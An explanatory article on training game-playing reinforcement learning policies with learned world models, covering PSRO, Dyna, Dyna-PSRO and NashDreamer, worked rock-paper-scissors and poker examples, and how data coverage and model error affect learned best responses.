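# Training game-playing policies on experience from learned world models, and the effect of model error

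## Games, best responses and planned experience

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. This method has produced strong players of board games, card games and video games, but it usually requires an enormous amount of play. One way to reduce that amount is to train a second neural network, a world model, on records of past play. The world model predicts what a player will observe and what reward will follow each action, so the player can do part of its training on these predictions. The main difficulty is that the predictions are never perfect, and a player trained on wrong predictions may learn the wrong behaviour.

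*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field in which the term "world model" can mean a video generator or a general-purpose simulator. In reinforcement learning, the term has the narrower meaning of a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a reward predictor. For games, *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models* (Smith and Wellman, 2024) uses a model that predicts every player's next observation and reward from all the players' current observations and actions.

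Smith and Wellman also distinguish real experience, which comes from play in the actual game, from planned experience, which comes from play inside the world model. Other authors call planned experience imagined, simulated or hallucinated. The distinction matters most when another real interaction takes more resources than another step of computation. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, give the example of automated cyber defence, where researchers make their network emulators fast by simplifying the attacker, the defender or the network. A world model might instead let a program learn from a small number of interactions with the full emulator.

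### Games, policies and returns

The general form of a game in this field is the partially observed stochastic game, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The game is always in some state, which may include facts no player can see, such as the order of the cards left in a deck. Each player receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action. The players' actions together form the joint action. The rules, sometimes with an element of chance, then determine the next state and each player's reward. One complete play of the game is an episode, and a player's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

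A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, based on what the player has observed and done so far. A player can hold several policies and draw one at random before each episode. The player's strategy is the set of probabilities for that draw, and a strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. A player's coplayers are all the other players, whether opponents or teammates. Players' rewards add up to zero in a zero-sum game and are identical in a common-reward game. General-sum games allow any mixture of opposed and shared interests.

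### Best responses, regret and equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against fixed coplayer strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, we can work one out by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Own action | Against rock (probability 1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Expected reward |
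|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 |

The best response is to play paper every time, for an expected reward of 1/4. A player who picks each action with probability one third earns the average of the last column, which is 0. This player's regret is therefore 1/4, the amount it could gain by switching alone to a better policy. In symbols, if Uᵢ is player i's expected return, πᵢ its current strategy and π₋ᵢ the strategies of its coplayers, then

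regretᵢ = max over π′ of Uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

NashConv is the sum of the players' regrets. In the example the opponent has no regret, because every action earns 0 against a uniform player, so NashConv is 1/4. A strategy profile with a NashConv of zero is a Nash equilibrium: no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose uniformly at random. (Some authors report exploitability instead, which in a two-player zero-sum game is half of NashConv.)

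A best response can still be a poor policy to settle on. If the uniform player in the example switches to constant paper, its regret falls to zero. But the opponent, who now loses 1/4 per round on average, could win 1 every round by switching to scissors. The opponent's regret is therefore 5/4, and NashConv rises from 1/4 to 5/4. For this reason, methods for finding an equilibrium train many best responses and need a way to combine them.

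A low NashConv also has limits as a measure of success. Murphy points out that in some general-sum games, a profile can be close to equilibrium, with nobody able to gain much by deviating, but give the players very different returns from those at the true equilibrium. Nobody can search every possible policy in a large game, so Smith and Wellman take the maximum over all the policies that the competing methods found. If a better policy exists outside that set, the measured regret understates the true regret.

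### Why learning from real play takes so long

Most game-playing programs use model-free reinforcement learning, which does not predict the game. The program plays, compares the rewards with its earlier estimates, and makes the actions that preceded good results more likely. Rewards are noisy, so this takes many rounds. Against the rock-heavy opponent above, paper's average reward is 1/4 higher than rock's, but the reward in any single round is −1, 0 or 1. A learner needs about 75 rounds with each action before the gap between the two averages is twice its standard error. Longer games are harder because a reward may arrive hundreds of actions after the choice that led to it, and results gathered with an old version of the policy become a less reliable guide as the policy changes. To train a single response policy in a two-player apple-harvesting game, Smith and Wellman allotted about one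 million experiences of 20 transitions each, or about 20 million transitions in all. A transition is one step of play, made up of an observation, an action, the reward and the next observation.

Learning the rules of a game can take much less data than learning to play it well. Rock-paper-scissors has nine joint actions, and each always leads to the same result. As Holeček and Lisý note, a tabular model would therefore need only nine transitions, and all further training could happen inside the model. No large game is this simple, but the example shows why world models are appealing. They let a player reuse what it has recorded about the rules repeatedly.

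### Solving a game with Policy-Space Response Oracles

Real experience becomes a still larger problem when a method needs many best responses. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, which works in this way. Each player starts with a small set of policies, perhaps only one that acts at random. PSRO keeps an empirical game, a table of estimated payoffs for every combination of the policies found so far, and repeats three steps:

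1. Solve the empirical game. A solver takes the payoff table and returns a strategy for each player, that is, a probability for each of its policies. The solution may be a Nash equilibrium of the table, although PSRO allows other choices.
2. Train a best response for each player. The coplayers draw their policies from the strategies found in step 1, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy against them over many episodes.
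3. Estimate the new payoffs. The new policies join the sets, and simulated episodes fill in the missing entries of the table.

Murphy works through the procedure for rock-paper-scissors. In one round of the procedure, player 1 has two policies, always rock and always scissors, and player 2 has always rock and always paper. Player 1's payoffs in the empirical game are 0 for rock against rock, −1 for rock against paper, −1 for scissors against rock, and 1 for scissors against paper. At this game's equilibrium, each player uses rock two thirds of the time and their other policy one third of the time, and player 1 loses an average of 1/3 per game.

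Training then looks for each player's best response in the full game. Against player 2's mixture, paper earns 2/3 and both rock and scissors earn −1/3, so player 1 adds paper. Player 2 adds nothing because rock and paper, which it already has, tie for its best response. Simulation gives the payoffs of paper against player 2's two policies, and the solver runs again. In the new solution, player 1 mixes paper and scissors, and player 2's best response is scissors. After player 2 adds scissors, both players have all three actions and the solution is the uniform equilibrium. NashConv in the full game is 1 in each of the two rounds before the last and then drops to 0, so progress need not be gradual.

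PSRO converges to a Nash equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game such as this one if the solutions and best responses are exact. In practice, the responses are approximate. Lanctot and colleagues were also wary of training against an exact equilibrium, because the new policy may overfit to it and play badly in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Their solvers therefore give every known policy at least a small probability of being played.

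Training uses most of the gameplay. Solving the table takes only computation. Filling it in does require gameplay, but the policies are fixed, so a moderate number of episodes gives a usable average. Suppose that two players have ten policies each and both add one. The table grows from 100 entries to 121, leaving 21 to estimate. At an illustrative 100 episodes per entry and 1,000 steps per episode, these estimates take 2.1 million steps. Training the two new response policies takes 40 million, at the 20 million steps each that Smith and Wellman allowed. The balance can shift with more players, because the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of players.

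Each round of PSRO requires more training. Lanctot and colleagues observed that a policy trained from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour that an earlier policy had already acquired. They proposed training a fixed number of policies in parallel, which takes less time, but each network still learns the game separately. Smith and Wellman's full PSRO runs used up to 20 million experiences, or 400 million steps. The rules of the game stayed the same throughout, so a world model that carried knowledge of them from one response to the next could make much of that play unnecessary. Smith and Wellman's Dyna-PSRO, which adds a world model to the PSRO loop, is based on this idea.

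### Dyna and the two kinds of planning

The idea of training on predictions is much older than PSRO. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a design for a single agent that learns a world model while it acts and uses the model to improve its policy. In a companion paper, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, gives the inner loop:

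1. Decide whether the next step will be real or hypothetical.
2. Pick a state. For a real step, this is the agent's current state.
3. Let the policy choose an action, and obtain the next state and reward from the world or from the model.
4. If the step was real, use it to update the model.
5. Move the estimated value of the state closer to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
6. Make the action more or less likely, depending on whether the result was better or worse than the old estimate.

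Steps 5 and 6 are the same for real and predicted experience. The learning algorithm treats a prediction as if it had happened, which is still the core of the method.

Sutton tested Dyna in a 6-by-9 grid maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. For every real step, the agent took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps in its model. With 100, it had usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it improved far more slowly, because on each trip it learned only one more step of the route, working backwards from the goal. The model let the agent pass information about the reward back through the maze while it was still near the start. The hypothetical steps replaced some real play with computation.

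Two further experiments changed the maze after the agent had learned it. When a barrier closed the short path, the simplest version of Dyna earned almost no further reward, while two versions built on Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, found the longer way round after about 800 steps. In the other experiment, a shortcut opened while the old path stayed available, and only an agent with an exploration bonus found the shortcut. The bonus made an action more attractive the longer the agent had left it untried, but slightly lowered the reward while the maze stayed the same. The agents without the bonus had no reason to revisit that part of the maze, so their models kept predicting a barrier that was no longer there, and such errors can last indefinitely if the agent avoids the places where they occur.

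Dyna is an example of background planning, which trains a policy on planned experience as if it were real. After training, the policy can act without the model. Decision-time planning uses the model during play. Before choosing an action, the player predicts where each option would lead and compares the results. The player may look one step ahead or search a tree of possible futures, as in MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi with a learned model. Murphy notes that decision-time planning is much slower at choosing each action, but it tailors the decision to the current situation and can cope with a change in the reward.

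Model error also affects the two kinds of planning differently. In background planning, wrong predictions shape the policy during training, though later real experience may correct the damage. In decision-time planning, they can distort any choice for as long as the player relies on the model. In both, errors compound when the model predicts many steps ahead, because each wrong prediction becomes an input to the next. A player can combine the two kinds of planning, as Dyna-PSRO does.

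### What other players change

Sutton's maze had one agent. Games differ from such tasks in three ways that matter for a world model: other players act, their policies change, and they may avoid parts of the game altogether.

Because coplayers act, a player's own action does not settle what happens next. Murphy expresses this by writing the game as it appears to player i:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), summed over the coplayers' actions a₋ᵢ.

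Here T is the true probability of moving from state s to state s′ under a joint action, and π₋ᵢ is the probability that the coplayers choose their part of that action. A model given only player i's actions learns the left-hand side, which depends on both the rules of the game and the coplayers' policies. Holeček and Lisý call this problem "policy-physics entanglement" and argue that a model for competitive games must be given every player's actions during training. Their system, NashDreamer, trains policies for two-player zero-sum games on planned experience from such a model.

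That mixture causes errors when policies change. A model trained on only one side of the rock-paper-scissors example would predict an average reward of 1/4 for paper. If the opponent then switches to playing scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, paper earns −1/4 and the prediction is badly wrong, although the rules have not changed. The table of nine joint actions would still be correct. In PSRO the coplayers' strategies change in every round by design, so a model isn't much use for later responses unless it separates the rules from the players. Holeček and Lisý argue that a strong opponent could make the problem worse by deliberately choosing the actions that the faulty model represents worst.

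Even if a world model's training data records every player's actions, it contains no examples of actions that nobody takes. A solitary agent can explore on its own, as Sutton's did with the exploration bonus, but a player in a game controls only its own part of the joint action. Smith and Wellman point out that coplayers may therefore keep some transitions out of the data by preventing them from ever occurring. In the PSRO example, player 2 held only rock and paper until the final round. Games between the stored policies would give a world model no examples of player 2 playing scissors, the response that player 2 needed to find. The minimum probabilities that Lanctot and colleagues assign would not fill this gap, because they keep known policies in use without adding new behaviour. Larger games have similar gaps. In Smith and Wellman's harvesting game, a player can tag a rival and remove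 it for a while. If none of the recorded policies ever does so, the training data contains no example of a player disappearing, and the model's predictions for a new policy that tags are guesswork.

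## Training a world model on recorded play

A world model is trained by supervised learning, which adjusts its weights to reduce its prediction errors on recorded data. Each recorded transition supplies both the input (what the players observed and did) and the correct output (what they observed next, and their rewards), so nobody has to label the data by hand. The designers choose what the network receives, what it must predict and whose games the data includes, and these choices determine what a policy can later learn from the model.

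### The Dyna-PSRO model

The world model in Dyna-PSRO works directly with observations. Smith and Wellman define it as a function

(o₁, …, oₙ, a₁, …, aₙ, m) → (o′₁, …, o′ₙ, r₁, …, rₙ),

where oᵢ and aᵢ are player i's current observation and action, o′ᵢ and rᵢ are its next observation and its reward, and m is the model's memory of earlier steps. One model serves all the players. For simplicity, Smith and Wellman made it deterministic, so the same inputs and memory always give the same prediction, even where the real game involves chance.

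Their main test game is a two-player version of Harvest, the apple-picking game. Each player sees a 10-by-10 window of cells, which may contain players, apples and walls. A player can move in four directions, turn left or right, tag, or stay still, and earns a reward of 1 for each apple. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, an earlier version of the Dyna-PSRO paper, describe a network with four parts:

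- The encoder turns each player's observation, action and identity number into a list of 256 numbers.
- The memory is an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. It takes in the encodings of all the players together.
- The observation head takes the memory's output and the identity of one player, and predicts the contents of every cell in that player's next window.
- The reward head predicts each player's reward.

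The encoder and the two heads use the same weights for every player, so anything the network learns about apples from player 1's window also applies to player 2's. Only the memory combines information from different players, which lets the network connect player 1's tag with player 2's disappearance.

For each cell, the observation head gives a probability to every possible content. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true content. If a cell turns out to hold an apple, a model that gave "apple" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive. The total loss is

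L = λ_obs · L_obs + λ_rew · L_rew,

where L_obs and L_rew are the observation and reward losses, averaged over the players, and the two λs are weights. In this version of Harvest, the reward is also a choice between categories, and Smith and Wellman gave it a weight of 10 against 1 for observations. In two games with image observations, where the model predicts the reward as a continuous number, they reduced the reward's weight to 0.01. The right balance evidently depends a great deal on how the game represents its observations and rewards.

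Training took 1.25 million updates, each on 32 sequences of 20 transitions. The first five transitions of a sequence only fill the memory, unless the sequence starts at the beginning of an episode. The network increasingly receives its own predictions as inputs during training. This technique, called scheduled sampling, prepares it for long rollouts. With a dataset of 1 million transitions, as in the Harvest experiment below, each transition passes through the network about 800 times on average.

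### NashDreamer's latent model

NashDreamer makes its predictions in a latent space, a compressed description of the game that the network learns. Holeček and Lisý adapted it from DreamerV3, a single-agent algorithm that trains policies on experience generated by a learned world model. Their version handles two players and separates the state of the game from what each player can infer about it.

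The model keeps a central state with two parts. One part, h, carries forward the history of the game. The other, z, is a random variable that captures what is new at the current step, including the outcomes of chance events. Each training step works as follows:

1. A recurrent network takes the previous central state and both players' actions, and computes the new h.
2. A dynamics predictor, which receives only h, gives a probability distribution for z.
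3. An encoder, which receives h and both players' new observations, gives another distribution for z. The model draws z from this one.
4. Decoders use h and z to reconstruct both observations, the reward, each player's legal actions and whether the game has ended.

The loss penalises reconstruction errors and any difference between the encoder's and the dynamics predictor's distributions for z. When the model later generates experience, it has no real observations to encode, so it draws z from the dynamics predictor.

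Leduc poker, a very small poker game, shows why the model needs both distributions. The opening deal gives each player one private card, with 30 equally likely deals. Before the deal, an accurate dynamics predictor should assign equal probability to all 30. The encoder receives the cards and can identify the actual deal. When the model generates experience, sampling z from the predictor produces a random deal, whereas a deterministic model would always produce the same deal from the same starting point. Using a random variable also risks posterior collapse, in which the model stops distinguishing between chance outcomes.

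The central state contains both players' cards, so a policy that acted on it would learn to rely on seeing the opponent's hand. NashDreamer therefore gives each player a separate recurrent network that receives only that player's actions and observations. The network's output represents the player's information set, the group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. The policy acts on this output alone, so it can play the real game without access to hidden information.

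Two further losses train these networks. The first requires their combined outputs to be enough to reconstruct the central state, which is possible because Holeček and Lisý assume that the players' combined observations always identify the true situation. The second requires each output alone to be enough to reconstruct its own player's latest observation and previous action. Without the second loss, in a game where one player could see everything, that player's network could reconstruct the central state alone, and the other network would not have to learn anything useful.

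Dyna-PSRO keeps each player's hidden information private in a simpler way. Its world model returns a separate observation for each player, and each policy processes its own observations with its own memory. Smith and Wellman train on short sequences from anywhere in an episode, whereas Holeček and Lisý always start from the first move. A network started partway through a card game would lack the evidence a player uses to infer the hidden cards. Holeček and Lisý acknowledge that starting from the first move will be harder to sustain in very long games.

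A model of this kind can learn the rules of a small game almost perfectly. Holeček and Lisý tested theirs on a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel that has no chance events. They compared whole rollouts with the real game across 10 independent training runs. Within 1,000 gradient steps (updates of the network's weights), the model made no errors about which actions were legal or when the game ended. Its observation error was near zero by 10,000 steps, but its reward errors settled only in the last third of a 30,000-step run. Holeček and Lisý attribute this delay to the reward being small and appearing only at the end of each game, so that it contributes little to the loss. Sparse rewards are also a difficulty in Harvest.

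### Why the model should receive every player's action

Both designs are centralised, meaning the world model receives all players' actions and observations during training. A decentralised model receives only one player's, so it can confuse the game's rules with the opponent's habits, a problem called policy-physics entanglement.

Holeček and Lisý give an example from Battleship, in which each player hides a fleet on a grid and the other tries to hit it. Suppose the opponents' ship placements in the data happened to correlate with the player's own. A decentralised model could learn this correlation as if it were a rule of the game and use it to predict where the enemy fleet is. Against a new opponent, real hits and misses would contradict the prediction, and any plan based on it would be nonsense. Hidden actions do not always cause such problems. If two of the opponent's actions always have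 the same effect, a model that cannot tell them apart will still predict the next state correctly.

To test the argument, Holeček and Lisý trained a centralised and a decentralised version of their model on a modified form of rock-paper-scissors, in which the reward doubles whenever at least one player chooses paper. The two versions otherwise had the same architecture, loss and training method. They trained each version for 1,000 gradient steps with 10 random seeds, while the players' policies were also learning.

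The centralised and decentralised models ended up equal on everything that did not depend on the opponent. Both learned the legal actions and the end of the game within 100 steps. The centralised model learned to predict the observations after about 200 steps, and the decentralised model after about 600. But the centralised model's reward error fell to zero, while the decentralised model's rose during training to about 1.0.

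At the equilibrium of the perturbed game, players choose rock and scissors two fifths of the time each and paper one fifth. A model that always predicted a reward of 0 would then be wrong by 0.96 per round on average, so the decentralised model was no better at predicting rewards than a constant guess. The test favoured the centralised model because the reward in a one-move game depends only on the joint action. It confirms that the problem exists, but it does not measure how much worse a decentralised model would do in a larger game, where observations reveal some of what the opponent has done.

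Evidence from a much larger game supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained world models of Rocket League, a video game in which two teams of two cars play football. Their main model receives all four players' video and key presses and generates each player's next frames. They also trained models on only one player's video and key presses. In these single-player models, cars that stayed off screen long enough had often disappeared when the camera turned back, and a car next to the ball sometimes merged into it. The four-player model largely avoided the disappearances, and Hu and colleagues never saw it merge a car into the ball. However, it also received three extra camera views, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra key presses.

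The same work suggests how much more training the additional inputs require. A four-player model trained from scratch produced very poor video on a training budget that was sufficient for a single-player model. It needed either twice that budget or the single-player model's weights as a starting point.

### The case for decentralised models

For cooperative tasks, Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) argue in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a centralised world model needs too much memory as the number of players grows. They add that its internal state may give players information they should not have, which NashDreamer's separate networks are meant to prevent. Their system, MATWM, uses a decentralised world model instead. All the players share one network, but it predicts the future of one player at a time from that player's own observations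 and actions. Teammates are treated as part of the environment, like the computer-controlled enemies in a single-player game.

MATWM has a component that predicts each teammate's next action from what the current player has observed, and the policy receives these predictions as an input. Training therefore still requires a record of everyone's actions, but MATWM uses the teammates' actions as prediction targets rather than as inputs to the dynamics model.

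A decentralised model goes out of date as the teammates learn, so Deihim and colleagues train it mainly on recent data. The chance of drawing a recorded sequence falls exponentially with its age. They argue that an up-to-date model can make old records useful again, because it can start from an old situation and generate experience that follows the teammates' current behaviour. The system's performance still sometimes dipped during training before recovering, and they suspect that the world model had temporarily fallen behind the policies.

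Favouring recent data makes sense when teammates improve together and will not need to play with earlier versions of each other. In PSRO, however, the solver can give weight to a policy from any earlier round, so a new response may face opponents that a model trained on recent play has largely forgotten. Dyna-PSRO keeps data from all rounds in one store, and samples and discards it at random. This is safe for a centralised model because a game between two abandoned policies is still a correct example of the rules.

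The number of players remains a problem for centralised models. They need a full record of what every player observed and did, which is easy to obtain when all the players are programs in a simulator but may be impossible with outside opponents. Smith and Wellman list this requirement as a limitation of their method. The number of possible joint actions also grows quickly. Harvest has eight actions, so two players have 64 joint actions in every situation, and four players would have 4,096. No realistic dataset covers every joint action in every situation, so the choice of which games to record matters a great deal.

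### What the data must contain

Smith and Wellman describe the problem using two strategy profiles: the behavioural strategy σ, which generates the training data, and the target strategy σ*, on which the model must perform well. The reach probability of a state-action pair, η^σ(s, a), is the probability of drawing that pair from play under σ. The strategic diversity of σ is the distribution of these probabilities over all states and actions, so it describes which situations σ reaches and how often. The word "diversity" may be misleading, because it does not refer to a single score for variety.

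Good training data then has to meet two demands:

- It must cover the target play. Wherever η^σ*(s, a) is above zero, η^σ(s, a) must be above zero too. Otherwise some of the transitions that matter will be missing.
- It should resemble the target play, so that η^σ(s, a) is close to η^σ*(s, a). Otherwise common but unimportant transitions will dominate the loss.

A dataset can have the required coverage and still be poor for training if the important transitions are rare. Suppose that one transition in 20 involves a tag under the target strategy, but only one in 10,000 does in the data. A dataset of a million transitions then contains 100 examples of tagging, but mistakes on them barely change the average loss. Smith and Wellman compare this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent that seeks novelty keeps watching television static because the static is always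 new. A world model trained mostly on such noise may never learn the few transitions that matter.

A model can still be usable when some transitions are missing from its training data, because a network can generalise. A model trained on examples of a player picking apples in one half of the orchard can probably predict the result in the other half. But generalisation is not guaranteed, so Smith and Wellman insist on coverage.

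It can also be hard to record play that both covers many situations and resembles the target policy. Random play reaches many situations but doesn't resemble competent play, while expert play is closer to the target but covers a narrow set of situations. The target is also unknown in advance, since finding it is the purpose of solving the game.

Smith and Wellman use PSRO to produce the data. As PSRO adds best responses, its games should increasingly resemble play at the final solution. They prove this for an idealised case in which the game has a unique Nash equilibrium and the best responses and estimated payoffs are exact. The distribution of data from the current solution then eventually equals the distribution at equilibrium. With approximate responses, the match is only approximate.

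Even data that perfectly matched equilibrium play would not be enough to train a best response, because a policy that is still learning spends much of its time in situations that equilibrium players avoid. Dyna-PSRO partly deals with this by recording all the real games that PSRO plays, including both the games that estimate payoffs and the training games, which contain the new policy's trial and error. PSRO has to play these games anyway, so no extra games are needed to collect the world model's data. In NashDreamer, policies can train on planned experience that matches their current behaviour, so much more exploratory policies can collect the real data.

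### The Harvest experiment

To test whether a mixture of strategies produces a better world model, Smith and Wellman trained seven models of Harvest, each on data from a different combination of three policies. One policy acted at random, and the other two, here called A and B, came from separate runs of PSRO. Every dataset contained 1 million transitions, divided equally among the possible pairings of its policies, so the model trained on all three policies had only about 167,000 transitions for each of its six pairings.

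Smith and Wellman then tested each model on 16 strategy profiles, covering every pairing of the three policies and a fourth, a PSRO policy that was in none of the datasets. The table gives the average losses over these profiles, with 95% confidence intervals from five seeds.

| Policies in the training data | Observation loss | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.63 ± 0.24 | 3.27 ± 1.29 |
| A | 5.33 ± 0.89 | 1.55 ± 0.72 |
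| B | 4.25 ± 0.74 | 1.52 ± 0.74 |
| A and B | 3.76 ± 0.67 | 1.16 ± 0.57 |
| Random and A | 1.99 ± 0.23 | 1.45 ± 0.72 |
| Random and B | 1.83 ± 0.24 | 1.78 ± 0.97 |
| Random, A and B | 1.45 ± 0.20 | 1.62 ± 0.77 |

Adding random play to a dataset of PSRO games cut the observation loss by more than half in all three cases but did not measurably change the reward loss. Adding a second PSRO policy also lowered the observation loss, but by less.

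Observation accuracy, the share of predictions in which the model's most probable answer is correct, was highest for the model trained on A and B, at 0.83. The model trained on all three policies reached only 0.68, although its loss was far lower. This can happen because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 in eight cases out of ten and 0.001 in the other two has an accuracy of 0.8 and an average loss of 1.39. A more cautious model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 in seven cases and 0.3 in three might have an accuracy of only 0.7, but its average loss is 0.72. The model trained on A and B may well have made confident mistakes on random play, which was absent from its training data but appears in seven of the 16 test profiles.

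Accuracy is a poor measure of reward prediction in Harvest because most steps bring no reward. In the 2023 version of the paper, Smith and Wellman report a reward accuracy of 0.73 for the model trained only on random play, against 0.50 for the model trained on A and B. The random-play model reached 0.73 by predicting "no reward" every time, which would be useless for training a policy to pick apples. Recall, the share of actual rewards that the model predicts, is a better measure. It was 0.26 ± 0.07 for the model trained on A and B, and 0.37 ± 0.11 for the model trained on all three policies.

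Smith and Wellman attribute the opposite effects of random play to the balance of the data. A random player moves without purpose, so its games add many observations that are of little use for predicting competent play, and accuracy falls. But a random player is also a weak competitor. Two PSRO policies tend to strip the orchard, leaving few apples to pick. A PSRO policy facing a random player has the apples largely to itself, so the data contains many more examples of rewards. Random play therefore improved coverage but made the data less like skilled play.

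Smith and Wellman considered the model trained on all three policies the most promising, because planning needs both observations and rewards. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is limited. The confidence intervals for recall overlap, and even the better model missed almost two thirds of the rewards. The test averages also include profiles that the models had trained on. The model trained on all three policies had trained on nine of the 16 profiles, while the model trained only on random play had trained on one. Part of the improvement must come from having trained on more of the test profiles, so the averages don't measure how well any of the models predicted the held-out policy.

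### Policies that are missing from the data

A world model used to find best responses has to work for policies that do not exist yet. The Rocket League model offers later evidence on this, at a much larger scale, because its training data is so uniform. All 10,000 hours come from matches in which copies of a single bot, Nexto, drove all four cars. Nexto presses keys at a nearly constant rate of about 390 actions a minute, while human players are slower and far more variable.

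Hu and colleagues found that the model nevertheless stayed coherent and responsive when people took the controls. It could also sustain a scene in which all the cars stood still, although the recorded matches contain none. This suggests that the model had learned something about how cars move in general, beyond how Nexto drives them. The evidence is informal because Hu and colleagues observed the behaviour in live play and did not score it. A model can also look right to a person but contain errors that a policy in training would exploit.

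They trained a separate network to identify a player's key presses from video, then used it to check whether frames generated by a single-player model followed the players' commands. The model carried out common actions almost perfectly but was much less reliable on the rarest, such as rolling in the air. The strength of each action's effect was correlated with how often the action appeared in the data, with a coefficient of 0.82. More varied data made the model follow commands better even after picture quality had stopped improving, so realistic frames are a poor sign that a model has learned what the actions do.

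The world model also makes errors in situations that the bots never produce. A ball that nobody touches for a while tends to start rolling towards a goal, because the ball is almost always moving in the recorded matches. If a player parks inside the goal, that player's view sometimes breaks up into noise before recovering.

The bots' habits also appear in the model's predictions. In about 40 minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that no player had commanded. The clearest cases came at kickoff. The bots start almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and the model reproduces the boost even when the human player holds back. Decentralised models also confuse rules with habits, but this model does so despite receiving every player's key presses. Key presses can only help if they vary, and because nearly every recorded kickoff includes a boost,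 the model has very little data from which to learn what happens without one.

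## Generating planned trajectories with other players in them

Once a world model can predict the next step of a game, it can take the place of the game in the training loop. The policies choose actions as usual, but their observations and rewards come from the model. In outline, Dyna-PSRO produces planned experience for a new policy, here called the learner, as follows:

```
for each planned trajectory:
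    draw one policy for each coplayer from its strategy
    observations ← a stored start state
    repeat until the rollout ends:
        for each player i:
            action[i] ← policy[i](observation[i])
        next_observations, rewards ← world_model(observations, actions)
        store the learner's observation, action, reward and next observation
        observations ← next_observations
    train the learner on stored transitions with a model-free update
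```

Planned play differs from play in the real game only in the start state and the call to the world model. Smith and Wellman update the policy with IMPALA, a standard model-free algorithm that learns from many games running in parallel. Eight processes play the real game and four play inside the world model. The learner trains on each sequence of transitions once, then discards it.

Each player acts on its own predicted observation, so a prediction error can mislead a coplayer as well as the learner. If the Harvest model leaves an apple out of the coplayer's predicted window, the coplayer's policy may walk away from an apple it would have picked in the real game. The learner then sees an apple that nobody competes for, and trains against behaviour the real coplayer would not show.

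NashDreamer runs the same loop with its latent model, and both players' policies learn from the planned trajectories. Holeček and Lisý point out that single-agent Dreamer systems need to reconstruct observations only while training the world model. In NashDreamer, each player's network needs a reconstructed observation at every planned step, so reconstruction errors can build up. For games with image observations, they suggest predicting a compact encoding of each observation instead of the full image.

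### Where a rollout starts

Dyna-PSRO keeps a store of initial states from the game and picks one uniformly at random for each rollout. Smith and Wellman chose this method because it is the simplest. If rollouts started in the middle of an episode, the trainer would also have to reconstruct what every policy remembers of the game so far.

A rollout that starts from an initial state must be long to reach the later parts of the game. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem for single agents with Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). MBPO picks a state at random from the recorded real trajectories and runs the current policy from there for k steps inside the model, which they call a branched rollout. It replaces a few long rollouts from the start of the task with many short ones that start at different points in it, so the length of a rollout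 no longer depends on the length of the task. Sutton's original Dyna is the special case in which k is 1.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains that the recorded data in MBPO determines both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts begin. Branched rollouts start from states the model has trained on but then follow the current policy, so the planned data is closer to that policy's behaviour than the old recordings are.

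Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer starts every planned trajectory from the first move and runs it for the maximum length of the game. The single-agent DreamerV3 instead starts one from each state in a recorded trajectory. NashDreamer generates as many trajectories as DreamerV3 would, so each real game of five-card Goofspiel leads to five planned games, and each real game of Battleship on a 5-by-5 board leads to 28.

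They give two reasons for not starting partway through. The technical reason is that the network keeps changing during training, so if the trainer saved the model's internal state at each step to resume from later, those states would gradually lose their meaning. The more fundamental reason is hidden information. A player chooses an action without knowing which of several situations it is in, and the right choice depends on how likely each one is. Those probabilities depend on the opponent's current policy, but recorded states reflect the opponent's policies at the time of recording.

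In a small poker game, for example, the deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The learner holds the queen, and the opponent bets another chip. If the learner calls, it adds one chip to the pot. It then wins the three chips that were already there if the opponent has the jack, but loses the chip it added if the opponent has the king.

Suppose that, in the recorded games, the opponent bet with every jack and every king. The opponent then holds a jack in half of the stored states that follow a bet, and calling gains an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 chip compared with folding. If the opponent now bets with every king but only one jack in nine, the chance of a jack falls to 1 in 10, and calling loses an average of 0.6 chips. A policy trained from the stored states would learn to call when it should fold. Rollouts that start from the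 deal avoid this problem because the opponent's current policy determines which hands are bet.

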